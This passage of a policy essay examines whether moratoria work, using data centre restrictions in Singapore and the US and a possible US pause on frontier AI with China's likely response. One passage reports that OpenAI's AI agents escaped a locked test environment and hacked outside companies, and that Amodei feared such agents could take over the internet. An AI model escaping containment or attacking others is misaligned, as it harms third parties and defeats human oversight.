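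Singapore's total capacity never fell, because companies could finish projects that already had approval, and it exceeded 1,400 megawatts by 2024. Meanwhile, data centres multiplied across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had only about 10 megawatts in 2021. By the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation, another 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, a commentary by the credit rating agency Fitch in Business Today. All of Malaysia had roughly 1,025 megawatts at the end of 2025, so either Johor grew very fast in six months or, more likely, the two figures are based on different definitions of capacity.

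Fitch says that Singapore's latest award fell well short of what bidders wanted, and expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor. This is leakage, but the size of it depends on how far Johor would have grown anyway. Suppose that by mid-2026 the restrictions had cost Singapore 600 megawatts (an invented figure). Johor's growth of about 1,100 megawatts would then be consistent with very different answers:

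| Johor's growth without Singapore's restrictions | Capacity that moved because of them | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 600 MW | 1.0 |
| 700 MW | 400 MW | 0.67 |
| 900 MW | 200 MW | 0.33 |

Dividing all of Johor's growth by Singapore's loss would give a leakage of 1.8, but this is too high because some of that growth would have happened anyway.

Johor had advantages over Singapore apart from the moratorium, including far more land and cheaper power. Building data centres in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, the second-highest price in the world after Tokyo. Most of Johor's growth came after 2022, when demand for AI computing rose sharply and Singapore's moratorium was officially over. If everything planned in Johor goes ahead, the state will have about 4,200 megawatts of data centre capacity, three times Singapore's capacity in 2024. Singapore has too little land and power to have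 hosted most of that, even if its government had allowed it.

A reasonable guess is that between half and three quarters of Johor's growth up to 2026 would have happened without Singapore's restrictions. Given a loss of 600 megawatts in Singapore, this implies a leakage of about 0.5 to 0.9, meaning that each megawatt lost in Singapore led to about 0.5 to 0.9 megawatts of extra capacity in Johor. A better estimate would compare Johor with places where land and power are just as cheap but that are too far away to serve customers in Singapore.

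American chip controls probably sent business to Johor too. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's chips could rent them in Malaysia, and that demand would have existed even without Singapore's pause. Some of that demand may now disappear. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. They also say that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

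Johor has also become more selective. Malaysian authorities have tightened requirements on energy efficiency, water use and renewable power, and in late 2025 the state government stopped approving the data centre designs that use the most water. As with Bitcoin mining in Kazakhstan, leakage may therefore fall over time.

Singapore got more efficient data centres and a limit on its own electricity use, but the effect on the climate is less clear. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, while Malaysia also burns a lot of coal, so a data centre that moved to Malaysia may cause higher emissions than it would have in Singapore.

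### American towns and a federal moratorium

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

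Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A town that wants to protect its water succeeds if the developer builds two counties away, but its electricity bills may still rise because the new site could draw on the same grid.

Local bans probably move far more construction than they prevent. A developer who leaves Singapore for Johor has to deal with another country's laws and grid, but one who leaves an American town only has to find another town. Suppose a developer has ten suitable sites, each in a different town, and each town has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is less than one in 100,000. If each town's chance of refusing is 90%, the chance that all ten refuse rises to 35%. If, in addition, only three of the sites can get enough power in time, the chance that the developer is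 refused at all three is 73%. Bans therefore start to reduce construction when refusal is widespread or good sites are scarce. Towns also copy one another, which makes widespread refusal more likely than it would be if they decided independently.

Moving a project still takes time, because a developer who loses a vote may have to apply again for permits and a grid connection. To measure the effect of these votes, researchers would need to record how many megawatts the developers of rejected projects built elsewhere, and how much later. It is too soon to do this for the November votes. But while chips are scarcer than buildings, blocking a project may not reduce the world's computing, even if its developer never finds another site, because the chips can go to another data centre.

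A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards are in place. If the country would otherwise have kept its 72% share of new AI computing, other countries would have to build about 3.6 times as fast as they do now to take all of it. If they could only double their pace at first, then out of every 100 units of planned computing, they would take 28 of the 72 that the United States gave up. Leakage would be 39%, and worldwide growth would fall by 44%. Leakage would rise as other countries built more power stations and grid connections, unless the United States also stopped the chips from going abroad.

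American computing power would also keep growing inside existing data centres unless the moratorium covered new chips. Nvidia claims that its latest generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one. An operator who replaced every chip could therefore multiply a data centre's computing power without building anything or using more electricity.

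## A pause on frontier AI development in one country

A pause on frontier AI development would restrict developers directly, for instance by forbidding them to train models more capable than today's, whereas a moratorium on data centres slows them indirectly by limiting the computers they can use. Most of the leading companies are American, so the debate is mainly about what would happen if the United States slowed down and China didn't.

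### What people have proposed

The heads of the AI companies have asked for slower progress, or for the means to slow down later, but mostly don't want a pause in the strict sense.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee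 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and then asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

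1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs government support, because some agreements between competitors might be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

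Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Amodei wants any slowdown by democracies to go only as far as it can while preserving the American lead over China. He also asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It outlines an American law that would, among other things, require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at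 least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its safety work.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

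In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He says the United States should therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get an agreement that binds both countries.

| Proposal | What would change | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Governments develop tools for slowing down | International, with no slowdown yet |
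| Anthropic's own measures | Outside evaluators, a six-week delay, a 14-day wait | Unilateral, by one company |
| Amodei's limits for democracies | Slower progress, eventually required by law | Conditional on keeping the lead over China |
| OpenAI's limits | No step up in capability without safeguards | Conditional on agreement among companies |
| Salib's deal | The United States and China both slow down | International |

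None of these would have the United States stop alone. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez comes closer, but it would stop data centre construction and leave research and training legal.

### The American objection

American leaders have nonetheless responded as though someone had proposed a unilateral stop. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. He called losing that edge a threat to national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they build, but also thought it important to stay ahead. President Trump favoured "guardrails" but played down the dangers, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report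 in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

Johnson and Trump add to the general futility argument. They say it matters who builds the technology first, so a pause could make the United States worse off even if it delayed AI for the world as a whole.

Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and told CBS News that the possibility that China would refuse to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. A slightly better model doesn't automatically give a country a stronger army, because military strength also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies.

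The answers affect how much a country would lose by pausing. If a few months' lead in AI gave a country a lasting military advantage, giving up that lead could be a disaster. If the benefits come mainly from using AI widely, a country could pause work on new models and still gain a great deal from the ones it has.

### The Chinese response

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

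The Chinese commerce ministry's accusation that the United States seeks "technological hegemony" is nearly the same as one it made on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents the accusation as a reply to Amodei. On 9 September, however, the ministry was answering American complaints about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It called distillation a common practice that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it, but also welcomed talks between the two governments.

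Chinese critics have a reasonable complaint about Amodei's plan. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei says a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to hold China back. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A government has little reason to join an agreement that its rival describes this way. Other critics doubted his motives because Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-weight models.

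Senior Chinese scientists gave more detailed reasons at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, objected to a few company chiefs setting the pace and suggested strict safety rules like those in aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, was more cautious, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

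Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's proposals. A system that can change its own objectives is one of the things people fear from recursive self-improvement, so both men would restrict some of the same work. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September listing six risks from AI, including risks to the political regime. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, argued that a winner-takes-all race would make it harder for the major powers to agree on common rules.

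In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attributes China's rejection of a pause mainly to geopolitics. He thinks China may change its position if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This prediction is plausible but hard to test before such evidence appears.

### How far behind China is

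How much a US pause could achieve depends partly on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged the frontier by only about three months on average. The two averages cover different models and periods, but the difference between them shows how much the estimated lag depends on the method.

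Chinese models may have come closer since then. The 2026 Stanford AI Index found a 2.7% gap in overall performance, and Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed this summer's Chinese open-weight models close to the American frontier. But models with similar scores can still be many months apart. If the best score on a test rises by one point a month, a 2.7-point gap is about three months. If it rises by only 0.3 points a month, as it might when most models already score near the maximum, the same gap is nine months.

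Comparing released models may also understate the American lead, because the leading US companies have stronger models they haven't released. China may have unreleased models too, but they are probably further from the frontier.

### How long the lead would last

Call the lead *L* months. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its old speed, the follower catches up in *L* months. But part of that speed may come from the leader. Chinese developers read American papers, use American software and train on the outputs of American models. If a fraction *f* of the follower's pace depends on a continuing supply of such help, a full stop by the leader reduces the follower's speed to 1 − *f*, so:

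time to catch up = *L* / (1 − *f*)

With a lead of 8 months and *f* = 0.4, the follower needs 8 / 0.6, or about 13 months. Both numbers are illustrative, and the newsletter essay *America First* notes that nobody has measured *f*. The essay suggests tracking how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. It speculates that if the share is large, US action alone might work nearly as well as global action.

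| Lead | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.4 | *f* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 23 months | 47 months |

The formula probably overestimates how long China would take to catch up during an American pause. It assumes that American help ends on the first day, but a follower eight months behind can keep learning from models and papers the leader has already released until it catches up. Catching up might then take closer to 8 months than 13, and Chinese progress would slow afterwards, when China had no leader left to copy.

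The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. If the United States halves its speed, the follower gains on it half as fast as during a full stop and takes about 27 months to catch up in the example. American developers would make about 13 months' worth of progress in that time and end up 13 months behind their original schedule, the same delay as with a full stop. In this model, a lead allows a fixed amount of delay, which the leader can use all at once or spread out.

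Thirteen months falls within the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger, but he doesn't want to give up the whole eight-month lead. A country that wanted to stay four months ahead could use up only the other four, which would give it about 7 months. This explains why he combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. If the controls cut the follower's speed by another 0.2, catching up from eight months behind would take 20 months instead of 13. But the controls also make China less willing to slow down.

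A single company can gain much less time, because its American competitors are closer behind it than China is. Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague, warns that if one major developer ignores an agreement, the world faces almost as much risk as before. He adds that the companies still need to agree on what "paced" development means and how to check it, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law against them.

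### Researchers, companies and algorithms

A pause would also give AI researchers whose main work became illegal a stronger reason to emigrate than the American stem-cell scientists had, since those scientists lost only federal funding. The researchers might not need to go to China, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the United Arab Emirates has money and wants an AI industry. If emigrants raised the follower's speed by 0.2, the 13 months in the example would shrink to 10.

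Whole companies would find it harder to leave the United States. They need enormous numbers of chips, which are mostly in American data centres, and the US government could refuse to let them export chips or models. Researchers who left would still take their knowledge with them. A slowdown that allowed safety research to continue would give less reason to leave than a complete ban.

Researchers' knowledge matters a great deal, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a pause that prohibited only training runs above that size would have left them legal. Public estimates of the computing used in training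 have typically been too high.

China already has the chips for a run of that size. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would be around 1.5% of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Any fixed limit also gets weaker over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a run just under the limit next year could match a run six times larger today.

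Chips remain important. Developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and they need still more chips to serve customers. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. China's chip shortage probably limits how many ideas its researchers can test more than the size of their largest training run.

### Whether progress would rebound

Some opponents argue that a pause would delay AI only briefly, even if every country joined it. They say chips would keep improving during the pause, and capabilities would then jump to where they would have been anyway. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, they argue, because society would have less time to adapt.

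In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger found no clear case of a technology that stopped and then caught up with its old trend. This is moderate evidence against a full rebound, though there may have been little to find, because few technologies have paused cleanly while the things they depend on kept improving. Bitcoin mining's quick recovery after the Chinese ban doesn't count as a case because mining returned only to its old level, not its old trend.

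For AI, the size of a rebound depends on what the pause covers. If algorithms multiply the power of training sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the chips available for a training run double each year (an invented figure), training normally becomes 12 times as powerful in a year. A one-year pause on both research and training would leave developers with twice the chips and the same algorithms. Training power normally doubles in a little over three months, so the extra chips would let developers quickly recover that much progress, but they would remain nearly nine months behind where they would have been without the pause.

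If the pause stops only large training runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms in small experiments. When it ends, they have the full twelvefold gain and have lost little more than the time it takes to train the next model. The rebound is therefore a serious objection to limiting only training runs, but a much weaker one to a pause that also covers research. The broader pause is much harder to enforce, because a small experiment looks like any other use of a few chips.

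A long pause would probably also reduce investment in chips, since fewer companies would need them for new models. Demand for existing AI products would limit that effect.

### Frontier AI and the conditions for a lasting restriction

Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions that seem to help restrictions last. These ratings are as rough as the earlier ones.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? | Reason |
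|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Partly | Few companies make advanced chips, but anyone can copy an algorithm |
| Easy to detect | Partly | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Good substitute | Partly | Existing models meet many needs, but not a government's wish to stay ahead |
| Large market | Partly | The United States could exclude foreign products, but China has a huge market of its own |
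| Shared norm | No | Many researchers favour slowing down, but both governments reject it |
| Penalties for non-members | Partly | The United States can withhold chips, and China can retaliate |
| Little profit before completion | No | AI already earns large revenues |

In the earlier cases, a tolerable substitute and a reasonable chance of detecting violations seemed closest to being necessary for a ban to work. Frontier AI only partly meets these two conditions. Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent", with no agreement yet on what is technically possible. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would also need to know whether those chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could probably tell the difference in an American company, but neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors do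 the same soon.

The lack of a substitute is probably the harder problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers limiting a powerful weapon without already having a replacement. If both governments regard AI as decisive, a mutual pause would have to break that pattern. If they came to see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, they would lose less by giving it up and have less need for a substitute.

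A shared norm also looks further away than it did for CFCs. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) reports, citing a leaked memo, that the United States was preparing in August to tell dozens of countries they couldn't join both its AI coalition and China's. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't restrain either country, but it could help each government learn about accidents that might change its mind.

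Salib's threat resembles the trade penalties in the ozone treaty, and chip controls are the obvious way to carry it out. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it would have to offer to relax those controls in return for a pause, or credibly threaten harsher measures. China has refused to let in many of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, which suggests that more chips might be a weak reward.

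The main advantage of a US pause is that the United States hosts most of the leading companies. This allowed a single order from Washington to take two of the most capable models offline worldwide in June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A pause by France, which has AI companies but none at the frontier, would barely delay frontier development. A Chinese pause would mainly widen the American lead and slow the supply of cheap open-weight models. Only the United States can currently delay the frontier by many months on its own, and it would lose that power if its lead disappeared.

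## Forecasting spread when some countries ban

To forecast how far a technology will spread when some countries may ban it, a forecaster first estimates how far it would spread with no bans. The forecaster then subtracts the spread each ban would prevent, allowing for the chance that the ban never passes or ends early.

### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, faster once people have seen them work, and slowly again when most of those who want them have them. A graph of the share of users over time therefore looks like a stretched S. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid maize in the American Midwest in 1957. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, give the usual formula, the logistic curve. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

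share of users in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the other three letters are the parameters to estimate. *K* is the ceiling, the share of people or firms that will use the technology in the long run. *m* is the midpoint, the year in which use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. *r* is the speed at which use spreads. If *K* is 60%, *m* is year 8 and *r* is 0.6, about 3% use the technology in year 3, 30% in year 8 and 46% in year 10. Use takes about 4.4/*r* years to grow from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths, or just over seven years in this example.

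A restriction can change any of these parameters. A moratorium that stops all use and then ends delays the midpoint. A permanent ban on some uses lowers the ceiling, and a slow licensing system reduces the speed.

The ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. For example, a curve with a speed of 0.5, a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint in year 8 reaches 4.8% in year 4 and 35% in year 12. A curve with the same speed, a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint in year 9.4 reaches 5.0% in year 4 and 63% in year 12. No survey could distinguish the two in year 4, so if a government bans a technology then, nobody can know from the data whether the ban has prevented a small industry or a huge one.

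The logistic curve also describes only how many people use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that how much people use a technology doesn't follow a logistic curve. The share of people who use AI could level off while each of them continues to use it more.

### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies arriving faster.

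Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured how late technologies arrived in each country separately from how intensively they were used. They compared each technology's usage curve across countries, after allowing for differences in income. A curve with the same shape but further to the right means the technology arrived later, while a lower curve means the country used less of it even long after it arrived. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, poor countries' lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened.

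Fink and colleagues repeated the analysis with 31 technologies, adding mobile networks and renewable energy:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, in years | Depth of use in developing economies, compared with advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
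| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Fink and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that developing economies now use digital technologies as intensively as rich ones, or more so. But the 3G and 4G data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The only technologies in the study invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, so the study provides little evidence on whether the gap in use is closing for recent technologies in general.

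The lags also depend on the starting date chosen. The paper dates electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and finds a lag of 37 years, although Americans were driving electric cars in the 1900s. The 56-year lag for solar power starts with the first silicon cell, which was far too expensive for a power station.

Forecasters can still reasonably expect short lags for software that runs on phones and computers people already own. AI chatbots reached most countries within a year or so, and countries now differ mainly in how many people use them. Microsoft estimates reported by IT之家 show that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Use has grown at almost the same rate in both since early 2025, when the share of people using it in the South was 57% of the North's, compared with 56% now.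 Microsoft describes a widening divide, and the gap did grow over that period, from 9.8 percentage points to 12.6.

Bans matter more when technologies spread quickly. When a technology took 42 years to reach a country, a five-year ban was a small part of the wait. If the technology would otherwise arrive in five years, the same ban could double the wait. If a country wouldn't have had the technology for another decade anyway, a ban there has no effect until that decade is over.

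### From one country to the world

Suppose a new machine is useful to 10,000 factories in three invented countries. The speed is 0.6 in all three, but the ceilings and midpoints differ:

| Country | Suitable factories | Ceiling | Midpoint | Factories using the machine in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 60% | Year 6 | 1,100 |
| B | 3,000 | 60% | Year 8 | 1,383 |
| C | 5,000 | 40% | Year 10 | 1,000 |
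| World | 10,000 | | | 3,483 |

The forecaster next decides which countries are likely to restrict the machine, and at what stage. Suppose only B is considering a restriction, and the forecaster sees a 60% chance of a ban on use starting in year 3. A ban on making the machine would need a different calculation, because factories in B could import it and B's curve might hardly change.

How much use a ban would remove depends on evasion and leakage. If 20% of the use that B would have had continues illegally, the ban reduces B's use in year 10 by the equivalent of 1,107 factories. If 30% of that lost use moves to A and C, because factories there take over B's orders and install machines to fill them, the ban reduces the world total by 775, to 2,709.

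B might also lift the ban before year 10. If the chance of this is 15% each year, the ban has a 32% chance of lasting all seven years (0.85⁷). Lifting it wouldn't close the gap at once, since factories need time to order and install machines. If B has on average closed half the gap by year 10, the world is still 387 machines short.

| What happens in B | Probability | World total in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
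| No ban | 40% | 3,483 |
| Ban, lifted before year 10 | 41% | 3,096 |
| Ban, still in force | 19% | 2,709 |

Weighting each total by its probability gives about 3,180 factories, 9% fewer than without any risk of a ban.

A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the forecaster thinks the curves are equally likely to be right, 20% too high or 20% too low. Combining these three possibilities with the three outcomes in B gives nine possible world totals, and there is a 94% probability that the total is between about 2,480 and 4,180. Uncertainty about demand contributes more to that range than uncertainty about B's politics does.

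Estimating evasion and leakage deserves more effort than estimating the exact chance of a ban. A ban still in force in year 10 would leave the world with 1,383 fewer factories if there were no evasion or leakage, but only 138 fewer with evasion of 50% and leakage of 80%.

### How long restrictions last

With a 15% chance of lifting each year, a ban has an 85% chance of surviving one year, 72% of surviving two, and 0.85ⁿ of surviving *n*. The median life is the point at which this falls to one half:

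median life = ln 0.5 / ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3 years

About a fifth of such bans would still be in force after ten years. If 5% of bans were lifted each year, the median ban would last 13.5 years. If 30% were lifted each year, it would last just under two years.

Past restrictions give a rough idea of what rate to use:

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Ended by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Anthropic's models | 18 days | Yes |
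| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Yes |
| Singapore's data centre moratorium | About 3 years | Yes |
| Brazil's ban on GM soybeans | About 4 years | Yes |
| EU halt on approving GM crops | 5.6 years | Yes |
| US limits on stem-cell funding | 7.6 years | Yes |
| US export controls on strong encryption | About 20 years | Yes |
| Belgium's nuclear phase-out law | 22 years | Yes |
| US controls on AI chips for China | 4 years so far | No |
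| China's ban on Bitcoin mining | 5.5 years so far | No |
| US rider against trials of edited embryos | About 10 years so far | No |
| US bar on federal money for research that destroys embryos | About 31 years so far | No |

The eight restrictions that ended lasted about 62 years in total, and the other four have gone about 51 years without ending. That makes eight endings in 113 years, a lifting rate of about 7% a year, with a median life of more than nine years. Leaving out the four, as Kelly's chart of past prohibitions did, raises the rate to about 13% a year and cuts the median to about five years. Counting the four as if they had ended today would also overstate the rate, since it would add four endings that haven't happened.

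Even 7% is only a rough guide. The cases were chosen as illustrations, not at random, and people rarely write about minor bans that nobody fought over. They also mix bans with export controls and funding rules. Adding a single case can change the rate a lot. Britain's 1719 law against recruiting artisans, which lasted until 1824, would reduce it to about 4%.

The rate probably isn't constant either. Two of the twelve restrictions ended within a month, because they were emergency orders that a company could satisfy by changing its product. A ban that has lasted ten years has usually outlasted the dispute that produced it, and may have created industries that depend on it. A forecaster should therefore use a high rate for a new emergency order and a much lower one for an old statute. Defining what counts as lifting also helps, since Singapore's restrictions continued after its moratorium ended.

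In the three-country example, a lifting rate of 7% would raise the chance that a ban in B survives to year 10 from 32% to 60%. The expected world total would fall by only about 2%, because B might never pass the ban, and the ban could remove only part of the total. The lifting rate matters far more for a forecast of B alone.

### Whether bans spread

The example assumes that B's decision doesn't influence A or C, but governments do copy one another. The best evidence comes from places that are easier to compare than countries. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied when the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of anti-smoking rule between 1975 and 2000. They found that cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities, responded to economic competition from nearby cities, and reacted to state laws. The effect of imitation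 faded sooner than the others. Large cities were less likely to imitate and better at learning.

If countries behave like cities, a ban by a major power might prompt a burst of similar bans within a year or two. Further bans would then depend more on how the early ones turned out. But countries may copy each other less than cities do, because cities within a country share a language, a national press and often a state government. No other EU country followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT in 2023, although several regulators opened inquiries. When several countries ban something at once, they may all be reacting to the same event rather than copying each other, as with nuclear power after Fukushima.

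Imitation can make extreme outcomes much more likely without changing the expected number of bans. Suppose each of ten countries has a 20% chance of banning a technology. If they decide independently, there is an 11% chance that none does and a 3% chance that five or more do. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a wave of bans. Each country's chance of banning is 35% if the wave occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The expected number of bans is still two, but the chance of none rises to 31% and the chance of five or more rises to 12%. A forecaster who treats the countries as independent will give too narrow a range.

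Permissive policies can spread in the same way. If the first country to lift a ban benefits, the rate at which other countries lift theirs should rise too.

### AI use where access is restricted

Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people using AI include several countries where American companies don't offer their products or the government limits foreign services:

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Neighbours, first quarter of 2026 |
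|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | Mongolia 16.7%, Vietnam 26.5% |
| Iran | 9.6% | 12.6% | Iraq 12.5%, Turkey 17.4% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 9.6% | Ukraine 9.4%, Poland 31.0% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 9.5% | Ukraine 9.4%, Kazakhstan 15.9% |
| Syria | 6.7% | 7.5% | Iraq 12.5%, Jordan 29.7% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.7% | Haiti 8.5%, Jamaica 24.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | |

All six restricted countries are below the world average, but restrictions probably don't account for the whole difference. Russia's estimated loss of users is zero if it is compared with Ukraine and 40% if it is compared with Kazakhstan. Neither is a good counterfactual, because Ukraine is at war and Kazakhstan isn't. In Syria and Cuba, AI use would probably be low even with full access, because electricity supplies and internet connections are so poor.

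Restricted access hasn't stopped AI use from growing. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. This is partly because people there have substitutes. An earlier report by Microsoft (2026) found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. But the share rose by only 6% in China, which has more home-grown chatbots than any of the other countries.

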